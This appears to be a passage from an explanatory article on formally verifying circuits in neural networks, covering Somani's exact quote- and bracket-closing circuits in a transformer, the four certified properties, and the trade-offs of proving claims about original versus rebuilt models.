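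The same conditions also make it possible to calculate a lower limit on circuit size. If removing parts A and B together breaks the agreement, every valid circuit must contain A or B. Hadad and colleagues collected such groups of up to three neurons on MNIST and computed the smallest set that includes a member of each group. No valid circuit can be smaller than this set. Some of the circuits they had already found were that size, so they are as small as possible.

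The circuit does not make the full network easier to verify, because each query includes both. An engineer who only wants to know whether the network is safe in the region could run the verifier on the network alone. The circuit is useful to someone who also wants to know which parts of the network matter, and for which inputs that explanation holds.

### Looking for an exact circuit in a larger model

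In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) first searched for exact circuits in a trained model the size of GPT-2-small, which has 144 attention heads. The model had two tasks, choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Somani selected each circuit on one set of prompts and tested it on new ones.

The first bracket circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right. After Somani added those prompts to the selection set and searched again, the next circuit got 255 of 256. The third got all 512, but only by keeping all 144 heads and 340 connections. The quote circuits made no errors in the first two rounds, but then a circuit with 17 connections missed one of 512 prompts.

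Both tasks need the same simple algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and copies its type. So the difference in circuit size reflects how this model happens to spread the two behaviours over its parts.

### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Even a small circuit in an ordinary transformer is hard to check exactly, because attention multiplies activations by one another and normalisation layers divide by a quantity that depends on the input. Somani therefore removed all 25 normalisation layers from the model during further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The model already used a version of attention that gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero, and an activation function made of two straight lines.

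Next, Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that use each token's identity and position to select which tokens to read. After Somani retrained the whole model to restore its accuracy, the model unexpectedly gave the right answers even with the programs switched off, so the programs were no longer responsible for the behaviour.

The solution was to freeze everything except the weights that carry the programs' output. These weights have no effect when the programs are off, so training them cannot create a new route around the programs. The original model already had such a route, since it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both heads off.

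The final circuit needs only one of the two programs and has three connections. The first MLP detects the quotation marks, and the program head copies the type of the opening one to the output. Gao and colleagues had found a similar mechanism in their weight-sparse models. Somani then checked four properties on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit always chooses the same quotation mark as a short reference program.
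- *Invariance*: prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same answer.
- *Edge necessity*: removing any of the three connections changes the answer on at least one prompt.
- *Robustness*: the answer stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to 0.01.

All four hold. Removing any one connection causes errors on 640 prompts, which are all the prompts with one type of quotation mark.

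Because the final step is linear, the largest safe change to its inputs is the right answer's lead over the other answer divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' weights. If the right answer leads by 3 and the differences add up to 200, every input can change by almost 0.015 before the answer flips. Across all the prompts, the lowest value of this limit was 0.01515.

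The whole check took 66.61 seconds. For a given prompt, the program's choice of tokens is fixed and every neuron is on a known side of zero, so the circuit reduces to a linear formula that a computer can evaluate in exact fractions. An earlier encoding took about 494 seconds to set up for a single prompt, so setting it up for all the prompts would have taken more than a week.

### What the certificate covers

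Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would also settle equivalence, apart from rounding. As Somani acknowledges, the certificate adds to this mainly through the other properties, of which only robustness covers infinitely many vectors. The results don't extend to other prompts. The solver found a counterexample among some artificial inputs of at most three tokens, which aren't on the list.

The proof also applies only to the circuit running alone, with the rest of the model set to zero. Somani checked the full rebuilt model only by running it, and it gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts. The robustness result would extend the proof to the full model only if the remaining heads and MLPs together changed each number in the final vector by less than about 0.015, and they almost certainly change it by more.

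The proof also does not show that the original model worked this way. The original head computed its attention from learned weights, and Somani does not claim that those weights implement the program. The bracket task has no verified circuit at this scale.

### Proving things about the model one has

The best example of a proof about an unmodified model is the work by Gross and colleagues on transformers that find the largest of four numbers. They trained 151 transformers in the ordinary way, worked out the algorithm in one of them, and applied the same proof strategies to all of them. The resulting bounds cover every possible input, and accepting them doesn't require trusting the interpretation.

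This is the only option for an outside assessor or a model already in use. Partial progress is also useful, because a weak bound can reveal which parts nobody yet understands.

Loose bounds are again the difficulty. The shorter proofs about a one-layer model that picks the largest of four numbers already loosened the bound by 30 percentage points. For language models, Ladner and Althoff could certify gaps only one layer at a time, because verifiers don't yet scale to the full model.

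### Building a model about which things can be proved

Rebuilding makes most sense for a developer who will deploy the rebuilt model. The proof is then about the system people use, so it doesn't matter whether the original worked the same way. The loss in predictive accuracy can be modest. Somani's final model has a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 25.6, compared with about 23.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

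The most attractive version for safety would put an important decision into a small part of the model that a solver can check, and ensure that nothing else in the model can override it. Somani's experiments suggest that preventing overrides is harder than checking the small part. The model had a backup route even for closing a quotation mark, and retraining made that route complete. The decision also needs an exact definition, which "refuse if the request is dangerous" lacks.

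The two approaches can be combined. A developer can train the model with a penalty on interacting features, or with most weights set to zero, which changes it only in ways that make it easier to analyse, and then prove the claim about the resulting model. But if the developer keeps using the original model, they have to bound how far it differs from the rebuilt one. That again requires a proof about an unmodified model, where errors compound in the same way.
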